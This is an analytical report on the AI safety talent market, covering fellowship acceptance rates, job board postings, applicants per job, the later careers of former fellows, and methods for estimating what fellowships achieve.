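Her guess that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year fits the few figures programmes have released. GovAI planned about 100 Seasonal Fellows for 2026, Horizon had 35 fellows that year, and IAPS had 29 in 2025. If the total is 500, the other 12 to 17 programmes would need to average 20 to 28 fellows each, about the size of IAPS's 2025 cohort.

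| Programme | Length and place | Latest dates | Applicants | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Seasonal Fellowship | Three months; London or Washington | Apply by 22 November 2026 for Summer 2027 | 18,000 applications in 2025 | 81 in 2025 (74 by another count); about 100 planned for 2026 | 0.4 to 0.5% (calculated) |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | Three months; Washington or remote | 1 June to 21 August 2026; next round in spring 2027 | More than 5,600 in 2025 | 29 in 2025 | About 0.5% (calculated) |
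| Horizon Fellowship | One to two years; Washington | Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026 | Missing | 35 in 2026 | Missing |
| Talos | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Future Impact Group | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Under 2% (hearsay) |

GovAI is the only one of the five with applicant numbers for two years. Applications rose by 86%, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The number of fellows rose by 125%, which implies 36 in 2024, so the acceptance rate rose slightly, from 0.37% to 0.45%. GovAI ran three cohorts in 2025 instead of two, including its first in Washington. It plans another Washington cohort for the winter of 2027, focused on how the American political system shapes AI policy. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists an application deadline of 12 July 2026.

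The 2025 rate is approximate because GovAI's annual report gives two numbers of fellows, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training, without explaining the difference. The rate is 0.41% if the number is 74.

GovAI does not state whether a person who applied to all three cohorts counts once or three times. The share of applicants who got a GovAI place that year was probably between 0.45%, if the 18,000 applications came from 18,000 people, and 1.35%, if 6,000 people each applied three times.

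The rate is also slightly uncertain because GovAI may have counted applications by the date they arrived. Some of the 18,000 would then have been for the London cohort that began in January 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows the work of 36 fellows from that cohort. Adding all of them to the 81 would still leave the rate below 0.7%.

IAPS (2025) selected 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants for a single cohort, an acceptance rate of at most 0.52%. Few people apply twice to the same round, so repeat applications are unlikely to explain this low rate, which makes it less likely that they alone explain GovAI's. The first IAPS cohort, in 2024, had only 12 fellows, but the number of applicants is missing.

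Horizon reports how many people it accepts but not how many apply. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) describes the 2026 cohort of 35 fellows as its largest, more than double the size of the first. Horizon's Career Accelerator had taken more than 60 people in two pilot cohorts, and Horizon planned to expand it to 100 to 150 or more people a year.

No reliable figures are available for Talos. The acceptance rate for the Future Impact Group (FIG) comes from one person who knows the programme well, and who wrote that FIG was fairly accessible to newcomers in 2023 but now, about three years later, accepts under 2% of applicants. Checking this would require the number of places and applicants at FIG.

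Broad advertising probably accounts for many of the applications to GovAI and IAPS. Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists scholarships and fellowships, advertised the IAPS programme as fully funded and open to several levels of seniority. Fundit advertised GovAI in similar terms. GovAI and IAPS both welcome a wide range of backgrounds, so a graduate in almost any subject can reasonably think they are eligible. Neither appears to have published how many applicants met its basic requirements.

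### Location, citizenship and credentials

Governance work usually focuses on one government, so applicants' suitability depends on where they can work and whether that government's rules allow it to employ them. A strong candidate for a role in Brussels may be poorly suited to a programme that places people in the US Congress. Technical fellowships also tie people to particular cities, mostly London and Berkeley, but a test for deception in AI models works the same way wherever the researcher lives.

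A reader commenting on Żurek's post complained that most fellowships are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people. Horizon fellows work full-time in Washington for at least a year. IAPS is a partial exception because it lets fellows work remotely, but under its 2026 call everyone had to spend 1 to 12 June in Washington. An applicant in Nairobi could therefore do most of the programme from home and still need permission to enter the United States.

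Citizenship rules vary by host. A US permanent resident can work at an American think tank. Executive-branch offices are generally more reluctant to take non-citizens, who find it hard to get the security clearance that many federal posts require. Equally able fellows in the same programme may therefore have very different numbers of posts open to them.

Law and policy degrees matter less for fellowships than for some government posts later on. IAPS strongly recommends a policy, technical, academic or government background but is open to others, and GovAI accepts people early in their careers. A newcomer without the right degree may therefore get a fellowship and face the requirement only when applying for a job.

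Eligibility conditions can shrink an applicant pool quickly when they apply together. Suppose a Washington programme has ten places and 5,000 applicants. Its host offices want US citizens who have a law or policy degree and can live in the city, and 5% of those who meet these conditions are good enough.

| Condition | Applicants left if the conditions are unrelated | Applicants left if every US citizen can live in Washington |
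|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Can live in Washington (40%) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| US citizen (30%) | 600 | 1,500 |
| Law or policy degree (25%) | 150 | 375 |
| Good enough for the programme (5%) | 7 or 8 | About 19 |

In the middle column, the programme rejects more than 4,990 people and leaves two or three places unfilled. It would report an acceptance rate of about 0.15%, although an applicant who met all three conditions had a 5% chance of getting in.

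The right-hand column is based on a more realistic assumption about citizenship and residence, since most people who can live and work in Washington are already citizens. That overlap alone raises the number of suitable candidates from seven or eight to 19, enough to fill every place. Relaxing a condition can have as large an effect. If the host offices in the middle column dropped the degree requirement, there would be 30 suitable candidates.

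### Why some places stay empty

Żurek does not name the governance programmes that had unfilled places or say how many places there were, so the total could be a handful or several dozen. She suspects a lack of qualified applicants, but many technical fellowships also accept fewer people than they could, which suggests that some of the causes are not specific to governance.

The largest programmes show little sign of a shortage of suitable applicants. GovAI more than doubled its fellows in a year and planned to add nearly a quarter more. Horizon says that staff capacity is the biggest obstacle to its growth and that it has placed all its fellows, so it presumably believes it could find more people worth placing. Both organisations are well known, though, and a smaller programme tied to one city or speciality could easily have a shortage.

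Any of the following could leave places empty, and each would leave a different trace in a programme's records.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Too few applicants above the bar | Fewer candidates than places met a standard that reviewers had set in advance, although mentors had room for more |
| Narrow mentor interests | Strong candidates reached the last stage and no mentor chose them; some mentors had waiting lists while others had nobody |
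| Late withdrawals | The programme made enough offers, but people declined after the waiting list ran out or too late for a replacement to get a visa |
| Overstated capacity | The programme had money and desks for more fellows than its mentors had agreed to supervise |

Late withdrawals are the explanation that fits Żurek's description least well. She writes that the programmes accepted fewer candidates than they had capacity for. If she means offers, the shortfall existed before anyone could withdraw. Withdrawals could still have contributed if she was counting the people who took part.

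Mentor interests probably matter in programmes that match each fellow to one mentor. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* says that a strong match with one mentor can often count for more than an applicant's overall background. A programme whose mentor specialises in computer-chip exports might receive hundreds of good applications but none from anyone who knows the subject. GovAI lets fellows choose their own projects, which should make mismatches rarer. Comparing the number of empty places at the two kinds of programme would be a fairly easy way to test whether mismatches leave places unfilled.

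A shortage of qualified applicants is harder to establish, because many selection processes rank applicants without measuring them against a fixed standard. ERA's *About the Fellowship* says that roughly the top 20% of applicants get a first interview. Inviting a fixed share keeps the interviewers' workload manageable, but the share would be the same in a strong year and a weak one. To show a shortage, a programme would have to write down its minimum standard before reading the applications, then count how many people met it. It should also check a sample of early rejections, in case reviewers overlooked qualified candidates.

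For programmes that serve a single government, the most likely cause seems to be a shortage of eligible applicants, since a few ordinary requirements can rule out almost everyone in a pool of thousands. For programmes built around particular mentors, a poor match between applicants and projects is at least as plausible. There is no direct evidence yet for either judgement.

### How the two routes compare

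The low acceptance rates at GovAI and IAPS are well supported, because both organisations published their own numbers. Their rates are roughly a tenth of the rate at MATS, well below the 3.5% or so that Pivotal staff report for their own programme in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and below the estimated 1.6% for the Anthropic fellowship. But two programmes are too few to represent all 15 to 20, and GovAI and IAPS may have published their applicant numbers partly because the numbers were impressive.

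Governance also seems to have far fewer places than research, where Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates in 2026. She warns that her sources sometimes count legal and policy work as research, so that figure may include some governance fellows. Her totals for both routes are estimates, but the gap is wide enough that governance probably does have fewer places.

It is much less certain that a given person would find governance harder to enter. MATS offers the closest to a fair comparison because all its applicants go through the same process. In Summer 2026, its offer rates were 5.4% and 3.8% for the two governance tracks and 6.4% for the Empirical track. Even allowing for people who applied to more than one track, that gap is small compared with the tenfold difference in rates between MATS and the governance specialists, GovAI and IAPS. This suggests that GovAI and IAPS have low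 rates mainly because of who applies to them.

Unsuitable applicants could explain the whole difference only if about nine in ten of the 5,600 people who applied to IAPS had no realistic chance. At a 5.7% acceptance rate, its 29 places would correspond to about 510 applicants. Such a high share of unsuitable applicants is possible for a widely advertised, fully funded programme that requires no coding, but it would be surprising. If only seven in ten had no realistic chance, about 1,700 serious applicants competed for the 29 places, and their acceptance rate was 1.7%, close to the estimate for the Anthropic fellowship.

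## Job openings, applicants per job and what fellows do next

Fellows finishing their programmes appear to outnumber advertised AI safety jobs. The field's main job board lists about 1,200 jobs a year, while Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Yet most of the former fellows who have been traced seem to work in AI safety. Both sets of figures have large gaps, so both could be roughly right.

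### What the main job board lists

On its job board, 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could contribute to a career reducing the largest risks from AI. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* gives an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. The number rose during 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a monthly record in January 2025. Staff had also become better at finding jobs, so some of the growth may come from a wider search rather than more hiring.

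A later dataset from the board contains 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations, dated 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. That is about 1,220 a year. Judging by the totals for one skill, postings rose from about 83 a month before June 2024 to about 115 afterwards, or nearly 1,400 a year.

80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it requires. Many postings have two or three tags, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

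| Skill tag | Kind of work | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Technical and governance | 1,571 | 43% |
| Software engineering | Technical | 758 | 20.7% |
| Information security | Technical | 683 | 18.7% |
| Data | Mostly technical | 83 | 2.3% |
| Policy | Governance | 890 | 24.4% |
| Legal | Mostly governance | 44 | 1.2% |
| Operations | Other | 702, or perhaps 554 | 19.2%, or perhaps 15.2% |
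| Management | Other | 512 | 14% |
| Strategy | Other | 298 | 12.2% of postings since June 2024 |
| Outreach | Other | 253 | 6.9% |
| Finance | Other | 43 | 1.2% |

The operations row has two values because that tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. The lower value is a rough correction.

Research is the most common tag. Of the 1,571 research postings, 414 also required policy skills and 362 software engineering. Excluding the postings that required policy skills leaves about 390 a year that are probably for technical research.

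The mix of skills depends on the employer:

| Type of employer | Postings | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

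These four groups cover fewer than half the postings. The person who sorted the postings used simple rules, such as looking for "university" in an employer's name, and left out many small companies, so the table can't show whether companies or nonprofits advertise more. 80,000 Hours found that nonprofit jobs were the most common kind for most of 2023 and 2024, but warned that, as a nonprofit itself, it may find those jobs more easily.

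The AI companies advertise fewer research jobs than their size suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had 239 postings with a research tag in three years, about 80 a year. The companies asked for information security more often than research, though AI safety training programmes rarely emphasise that skill.

Research skills matter even less in the 349 leadership postings, which the analysis identified by job titles containing words such as "Director" or "Head". Of these, 8.6% had a research tag and 52% had a management tag. Some of these jobs surely require technical knowledge that the tags leave out, but a research fellowship is not an obvious preparation for most of them.

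Other evidence also points to demand for generalists. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. GovAI has a reason to stress this demand because it is advertising a programme for these people, but other employers are hiring them. Kairos (2026), which had three staff in January and now has 12, is recruiting for ten roles, nearly all in management or operations.

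Most jobs on the board are for people with some experience. 80,000 Hours found that posts asking for one to four years of experience and those asking for five to nine were the most common and had grown the most. There were fewer entry-level and senior posts. There may be more senior jobs than the board shows, because employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they want very experienced people but don't always advertise for them.

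### Government hiring in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accounts for 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. The other public bodies in the dataset, mostly American and British, posted 171 jobs in three years. About three-quarters of those 171 required policy skills and only 12% required software engineering, compared with 33% at UK AISI. Engineers who want to work on AI safety in government therefore have few advertised alternatives to UK AISI in London.

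UK AISI was still hiring in the summer of 2026. The deadline to apply for its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* role was 30 August.

US federal government cuts began to affect the job market early in 2025. That February, when the Trump administration started looking for roles to cut, 80,000 Hours saw more people searching its job board for work in Washington. It is unclear how many AI policy posts agencies have since cut or left empty.

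The cuts probably added applicants as well as removing jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that upheaval in government, nonprofits and large technology companies has released experienced people who want mission-driven work. It is based on 25 interviews with people moving into the field and organisations in it. Two interviewees, one from government and one from international policy, each knew of groups of colleagues considering a move to AI safety. New governance fellows may therefore be competing with people who have spent decades in government.

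### How many people apply for each job

Few AI safety employers publish how many people apply for each job. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding screen, a take-home test, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, but gives no applicant numbers. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, do not appear to publish any either.

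The best recent figure is in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which reports that an unnamed employer received 670 applications for one special projects post. If the employer filled the post, about 0.15% of applications succeeded.

A hiring manager quoted in the same interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. If 20 equally strong people compete for one post, each has a 5% chance. If every round is independent and ends in a hire, someone who was always among those 20 would have a 40% chance of at least one offer after ten rounds and a 72% chance after 25. A strong candidate could therefore be rejected for months without doing anything wrong.

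More figures are available for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and shares many employers with AI safety. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Ball (2025) reports that most of the about 25 jobs she applied for in the movement attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and that one at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, attracted more than 1,200.

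An 80,000 Hours staff member replied to Ball with lower numbers. Her five hiring rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants, although she thought a recent round for a careers adviser had drawn around 500. Someone else guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications at Open Philanthropy were low-effort and had no chance. If so, that round might have had as few serious candidates as a round with 400 applicants.

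Older figures are lower still. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) averaged 54 applications per position. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had hired regularly since 2020, still got 60 or more applications per offer for non-management roles, but consistently far fewer for management roles.

| Employer and role | Year | Applications | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI safety employer, special projects | Reported in 2026 | 670 | Missing |
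| Open Philanthropy, role missing | 2025 | More than 1,200 (applicant's report) | Missing |
| 80,000 Hours, five rounds | 2025 or earlier | 91 to 137 each | Missing |
| 80,000 Hours, careers adviser | 2025 or earlier | About 500 (from memory) | Missing |
| CEA, seven core roles | Missing; probably history | 54 per position on average | 7, or about 1.9% of applications |
| Rethink Priorities, non-management roles | From 2020; history | 60 or more per offer | Missing |
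| CEA, copyeditor | 2019; history | 183 | 1 |
| METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The table compares different employers and different jobs, so the apparent steep rise doesn't establish a trend. The copyeditor round already had 183 applicants in 2019. Establishing a trend would require one employer's figures for similar posts over several years.

Large numbers of applicants are also normal outside AI safety. HR Dive (2026) reports an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024, using data from the recruiting-software firm Employ on industries from technology to hospitality. The special projects post drew 670 applications, about 2.6 times the 2025 average. The five rounds at 80,000 Hours averaged about 111 applicants each, less than half the 2025 average. These counts therefore don't show that AI safety jobs are unusually competitive,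 though the jobs might still be if a larger share of their applicants are well qualified.

### Comparing fellows with openings

Żurek's estimate amounts to between 1.6 and 2.1 research fellows for every job posted on the board in an average year.

The number of fellows per posting depends heavily on which postings they could realistically fill. If research fellows could apply only for research posts without a policy tag, there would be five or six fellows per posting. Including software engineering posts without a research tag lowers this to four or five. Żurek guesses that there are a few hundred governance fellows a year. If there are 500, that is fewer than two for each of the roughly 300 policy postings. Governance fellowships may have lower acceptance rates, but these rough numbers suggest that their graduates compete with fewer other fellows per posting than research fellows do.

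These ratios compare a year's fellowship graduates with a year's job advertisements, and each count has several omissions. They are not unemployment rates, which would require the number of people looking for work in the field and the number already working in it at one point in time.

Many jobs are never posted on the job board. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that having worked with a candidate, or a strong reference from a trusted colleague, counted more than interviews or publications. Employers use fellowships to observe people for months before hiring them, so some fellows get jobs that were never advertised. MATS also found that many of the jobs putting safety research into products go to engineers the AI companies already employ, so these jobs don't appear on the board and most fellows can't get them.

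Some fellows don't look for a job right after their fellowship, but return to a degree, start a second fellowship or stay on with funding. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Those fellows may look for work later, so extensions can delay competition for jobs until the following year without reducing it.

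Other gaps make the ratios overstate fellows' chances of finding a job. Some postings are for senior staff, and some only invite people to express interest in future jobs. Fellows also compete with applicants who never did a fellowship and with people from earlier years who are still looking. One posting can lead to several hires or none.

The table shows how much these gaps matter. It assumes that 1,500 fellows look for work in a year and that the board keeps listing jobs at its recent pace of 1,380 a year. The other numbers are invented.

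| Assumption | Jobs for fellows | Fellows per job |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of listed jobs suit newcomers; no unlisted jobs | 552 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus as many unlisted jobs | 1,104 | 1.4 |
| The same as the second row, but a third go to people who did no fellowship | 736 | 2.0 |
| 60% of listed jobs suit newcomers, plus as many unlisted jobs | 1,656 | 0.9 |

Reasonable assumptions can thus lead to an estimate of either a serious shortage of jobs or slightly more jobs than fellows. The estimate depends most on the number of unlisted jobs, which nobody seems to have counted.

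The size of the field is a reason to doubt the more optimistic rows. The public tally of people working in AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, an increase of roughly 230 a year. The board listed five times that many jobs, but some postings replace people who left, and others are for security staff, whom the tally would not count. The tally also misses some people. But if the field grew by only a few hundred jobs a year, it could not keep hiring 2,000 new fellows a year for long.

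### Where former fellows work

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the largest public dataset of former fellows, with 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Another 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their dedicated safety teams.

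Clay describes the 80% as a preliminary result. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged whether each job counted as AI safety without using a formal definition. The dataset also includes people who were still doing their fellowships, and counting them as employed in the field would raise the figure.

The sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left for banking has less reason to mention it than someone applying for safety jobs. If the dataset covered half of all former fellows and only 50% of those missing from it worked in AI safety, the true share would be 65%.

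MATS has reported much the same share as Clay, about 80%, for people who finished before 2025. Leaving out recent fellows gives people time to find a job, but the figure then describes a smaller field with fewer graduates. MATS and other programmes have grown a lot since then, so people finishing now could do worse than those who finished two years ago, even if the programmes have improved.

The dataset is more informative about people who do several fellowships. It shows that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done fellowships both before and after.

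| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another fellowship afterwards. Clay concludes that ERA may be an earlier step than its reputation suggests. He also finds it inefficient that more than one in ten fellows go on to another programme at a similar level. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that a career change may take some people six months instead of three. The true rates of repeat fellowships are probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles and recent fellows have had little time to start another.

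The figures that smaller programmes report vary widely, partly because each defines success differently. LASR Labs says that 90% of its former fellows have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos counts 58 of 83, or 70%. BlueDot, which mainly runs courses, says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term or say how many graduates the figure covers.

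Kairos, which runs SPAR, found around 80 past participants across all its programmes who now work full-time in AI safety. It used an AI agent to search for them, then checked each result by hand, which reduces the risk of counting the wrong jobs. Kairos doesn't report how many people it searched for, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Anthropic said in a call for applications due by 12 January 2026 that it had made full-time offers to over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts. It warned applicants that an offer was not guaranteed. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, gives a range of 25 to 50% without citing a source.

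Both figures could be right if the rate differed between cohorts. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people, and with 12 fellows the difference between 25% and 50% is only three offers. More than 200 people have now been fellows, and the earlier rate may not hold for them. The figures count offers, not acceptances, and do not show how many offers were for safety work.

Anthropic's rate is not directly comparable to the 80% at MATS, because Anthropic counts offers from one employer while MATS counts work anywhere in the field. Anthropic also looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, so its fellowship is partly a long job trial.

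### Whether fellowships change careers

These outcome figures don't measure the effect of a fellowship. Programmes choose capable people who are already interested in AI safety, many of whom might have found jobs in the field anyway. If 80% of fellows work in AI safety and 75% would have done so without the fellowship, it brought only 5% of them into the field. It may still have helped others start sooner or do better work.

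An audit of 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship, found that none had published a comparison of participants with people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they used to support their outcome claims.

Programmes that try to estimate their effect mostly ask their own fellows. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* reports that, in its latest survey, former fellows said their time there had increased the impact they would have in AI governance by around 40%, which seems hard for anyone to measure about themselves. In an older MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but only 46% of those asked responded, and the 78% includes people who said only "possibly".

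In the same MATS survey, about 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. People willing to do months of unpaid research would probably have found another way into the field without MATS, which may help explain why selection matters so much.

Kairos offers somewhat better evidence, because it works with people at an early stage. It surveys participants before and after its programmes, and many of those it traced hadn't dealt with any other AI safety programme. But someone with no other fellowship on record could still have taught themselves, or got a job directly. Before-and-after surveys also can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those months.

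Comparing fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed a place would give more convincing evidence of a fellowship's effect. People just above and just below an admission cut-off are nearly the same, so if they later have very different careers, the offer is probably the reason. Researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

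A programme would first have to define success, for example as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. It would then take its selection scores and look up the later careers of applicants on both sides of the cut-off. Public profiles would supply much of this information, but the person searching them would need to be equally careful with both groups, and ideally would not know who got in. The programme would also need a legal basis for reusing application data, such as fresh consent.

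Not everyone with an offer accepts, and some rejected applicants get in next time, so the calculation must allow for both:

effect of taking part = difference in success ÷ difference in participation

Suppose 70% of people just above the cut-off later work in AI safety, compared with 55% of those just below, a difference of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 86% of the first group took part and 20% of the second got in at a later round, a difference in participation of 66 points. Dividing 0.15 by 0.66 gives an effect of about 23 percentage points for people whose participation depended on the offer.

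One cohort would be too small. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 160 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 55%, and a regression discontinuity needs more. Even the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list at MATS in Summer 2026 would be too few. Combining several cohorts or programmes would help if they all measured success the same way.

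MATS would also have trouble finding a suitable cut-off. Mentors ranked almost none of the applicants who narrowly passed its central screening, so those applicants were nearly as unlikely to become fellows as those who narrowly failed. The final decisions determined who got in, but each research stream ranked its own candidates, so there is no single list. Comparing people on the waiting list with the lowest-ranked people who got offers in the same streams would be less rigorous but more practical.

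Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected reveals little about a programme's effect on its strongest fellows, who may account for most of its impact. However, the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may matter more to people near the cut-off. A lottery among all suitable applicants would show the effect on both groups, but mentors, who at MATS volunteer their time, would have to give up some control over which fellows they take.

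Applicants who narrowly miss one programme often get into another. If many of those who narrowly miss MATS join Astra or LASR Labs instead, comparing them with MATS fellows measures how much more MATS helps than those programmes do. The comparison could find no difference even if all three programmes helped a great deal.

Competition for the same jobs causes the opposite problem. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a near miss, the fellow counts as a success and the near miss as a failure. The programme then appears to have a large effect, although the number of people working in AI safety has not changed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask employers who they would have hired instead, if anyone.

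Programmes could start collecting better evidence soon. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, says it aims to publish a comparison group or follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to be included, and hopes it will also help track what programmes achieve. If enough rejected applicants join, programmes could pool data on those they narrowly rejected, but the database will have the same bias as the LinkedIn profiles if mainly successful people join.

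## Why applicants queue while employers report shortages

Most applicants for AI safety work would need supervision at first, while employers mainly lack people who can supervise others or work independently. The number of applicants can therefore grow while posts stay empty. The evidence for this explanation is strongest in technical research. In operations and similar work, some employers may also be overlooking suitable people.

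### What brought in more applicants

No survey seems to have asked applicants why they applied, so it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed.

The best documented cause is the field's own recruitment. 80,000 Hours began to publicise "talent gaps" in 2015. Its *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* lists the people AI work needed most: machine-learning researchers who understand safety, strategy and policy researchers, people qualified for influential government posts, and people who can run operations at small organisations. The first three groups belong to technical alignment or governance. By 2025, the 80,000 Hours newsletter had more than 500,000 subscribers.

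A 2018 hiring round at the funder Open Philanthropy gives some direct evidence that encouraging people to apply brings in strong candidates. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, judged that 26% of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, about 15 people, plausibly would not have applied if Open Philanthropy had not approached them. He judged the same of three of the five people it hired. By "plausibly" he meant a chance of at least 25%, so the true numbers may be smaller.

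Student groups and introductory courses also bring people in. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek writes that university groups reach huge numbers of promising young people, and that one small organisation, Kairos, can support them all. Most of the groups' organisers want to become researchers, partly because they tend to study computer science and partly because technical jobs usually pay better. The groups therefore probably produce more candidates for technical roles than for operations. It is unknown how many members go on to apply for fellowships.

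Some evidence suggests that public attention to AI is a cause. In this year's 25 interviews with career changers and employers, five people said public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals well outside the existing community. At least three of the career changers had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field.

Better pay may have attracted more applicants, since only about 30% of respondents to MATS's older survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. But nobody appears to have compared stipends with application numbers over several years, and any rise in pay happened at the same time as all the other changes.

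A weak job market for young programmers may also have increased applications, though there is even less direct evidence for this. The career changers in the interviews had 15 years of experience on average, so their accounts are of little use for understanding recent graduates. Across all industries, the average number of applications per job rose by about a quarter from 2024 to 2025, so some of the growth in AI safety applications may have had causes outside the field.

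Part of the general rise in applications may come from AI tools that make them quicker to write. Recruiters in the field describe CVs that match the job description too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. Such applications increase the total without adding anyone an employer could hire.

### How employers came to call themselves talent-constrained

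The claim that the field lacks people is about a decade old, and applicants have disputed it for most of that time. According to 80,000 Hours, large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, started to pay for work on AI and similar problems from 2014 onwards. As a result, demand for certain specialists grew faster than the number of people who could do the work.

80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) polled 37 leaders in effective altruism, mostly at a meeting in Oakland that June. On average, they rated a lack of talent 2.8 out of 4 as a constraint on their organisations, and a lack of money 1.5. For their own organisations, they most often wanted operations staff (20 votes), managers (20) and general researchers (19). For the movement as a whole, government and policy experts came first with 23 votes, and machine-learning experts got 19. Philosophers got two votes in one list and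 none in the other, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of philosophy graduates.

Even then, "talent" meant particular kinds of people. 80,000 Hours also warned that many answers were probably gut reactions, and on average only 25 people answered each question.

Open Philanthropy put applicants for its research analyst jobs through a CV screen, three work tests and an interview, and offered the best a three-month paid trial. Muehlhauser reports that more than 100 applicants had very strong CVs and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. Open Philanthropy invited 17 to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, plus one person whose test results were so good that they skipped the trial.

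He concluded that the applicants were strong but Open Philanthropy was weak at assessing them and putting them to work. Much of the work was new, so he had few finished examples or training materials to give people. It usually took about two months of the trial to tell whether someone was a good fit. He suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy turned away could excel there later.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a 2019 forum post, describes the same market from an applicant's side. The applicant, who used a pseudonym, had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications, but applied for 20 positions in a year and got no offers. The applicant recorded 298 hours of work on these applications, more than seven weeks of full-time work, and only four of the employers paid for any of that time.

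The author's longest application, for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended in rejection after a second work test. Someone who replied to the post had got into the same programme after about 30 hours of work, although Open Philanthropy had rejected them both. The author had come to feel that when organisations asked for people, they meant more capable people.

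By April 2019, 80,000 Hours had accepted that its language was misleading. It now argued that fields lack specific skills, and that a talent gap may even be a sign that most people can't easily contribute, because employers would have no trouble hiring if the skills were common. It added that a typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still reject most of them.

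Part of the confusion came from an unusual definition of "talent-constrained" that 80,000 Hours and others sometimes used. They called an organisation talent-constrained if someone who could get a job there would help it more by taking the job than by earning money elsewhere and donating. An organisation that rejects 99% of its applicants can meet this definition, because the definition covers only people who could get the job.

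*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* estimates that most technology companies working on AI safety get more than 100 applications per position, so even one of the five best candidates is more likely to be rejected than to get an offer. In 2022, its author had assumed that a machine-learning PhD student could easily find a job in a field that was short of researchers.

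The dispute came up again in February 2026 in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum discussion about why people with excellent credentials still could not find work. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants often lacked the exact skills or knowledge of the field that a role required, and that organisations often could not manage more staff. Some readers found this unsatisfying and argued that if organisations can't take on more people, it is misleading to tell the public that the field needs them.

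### How a shortage and a queue can exist together

An employer has a shortage at its hiring bar when it has money for a post but would rather leave it empty than hire any available applicant. The bar often depends on both a new hire's ability and how much help they would need.

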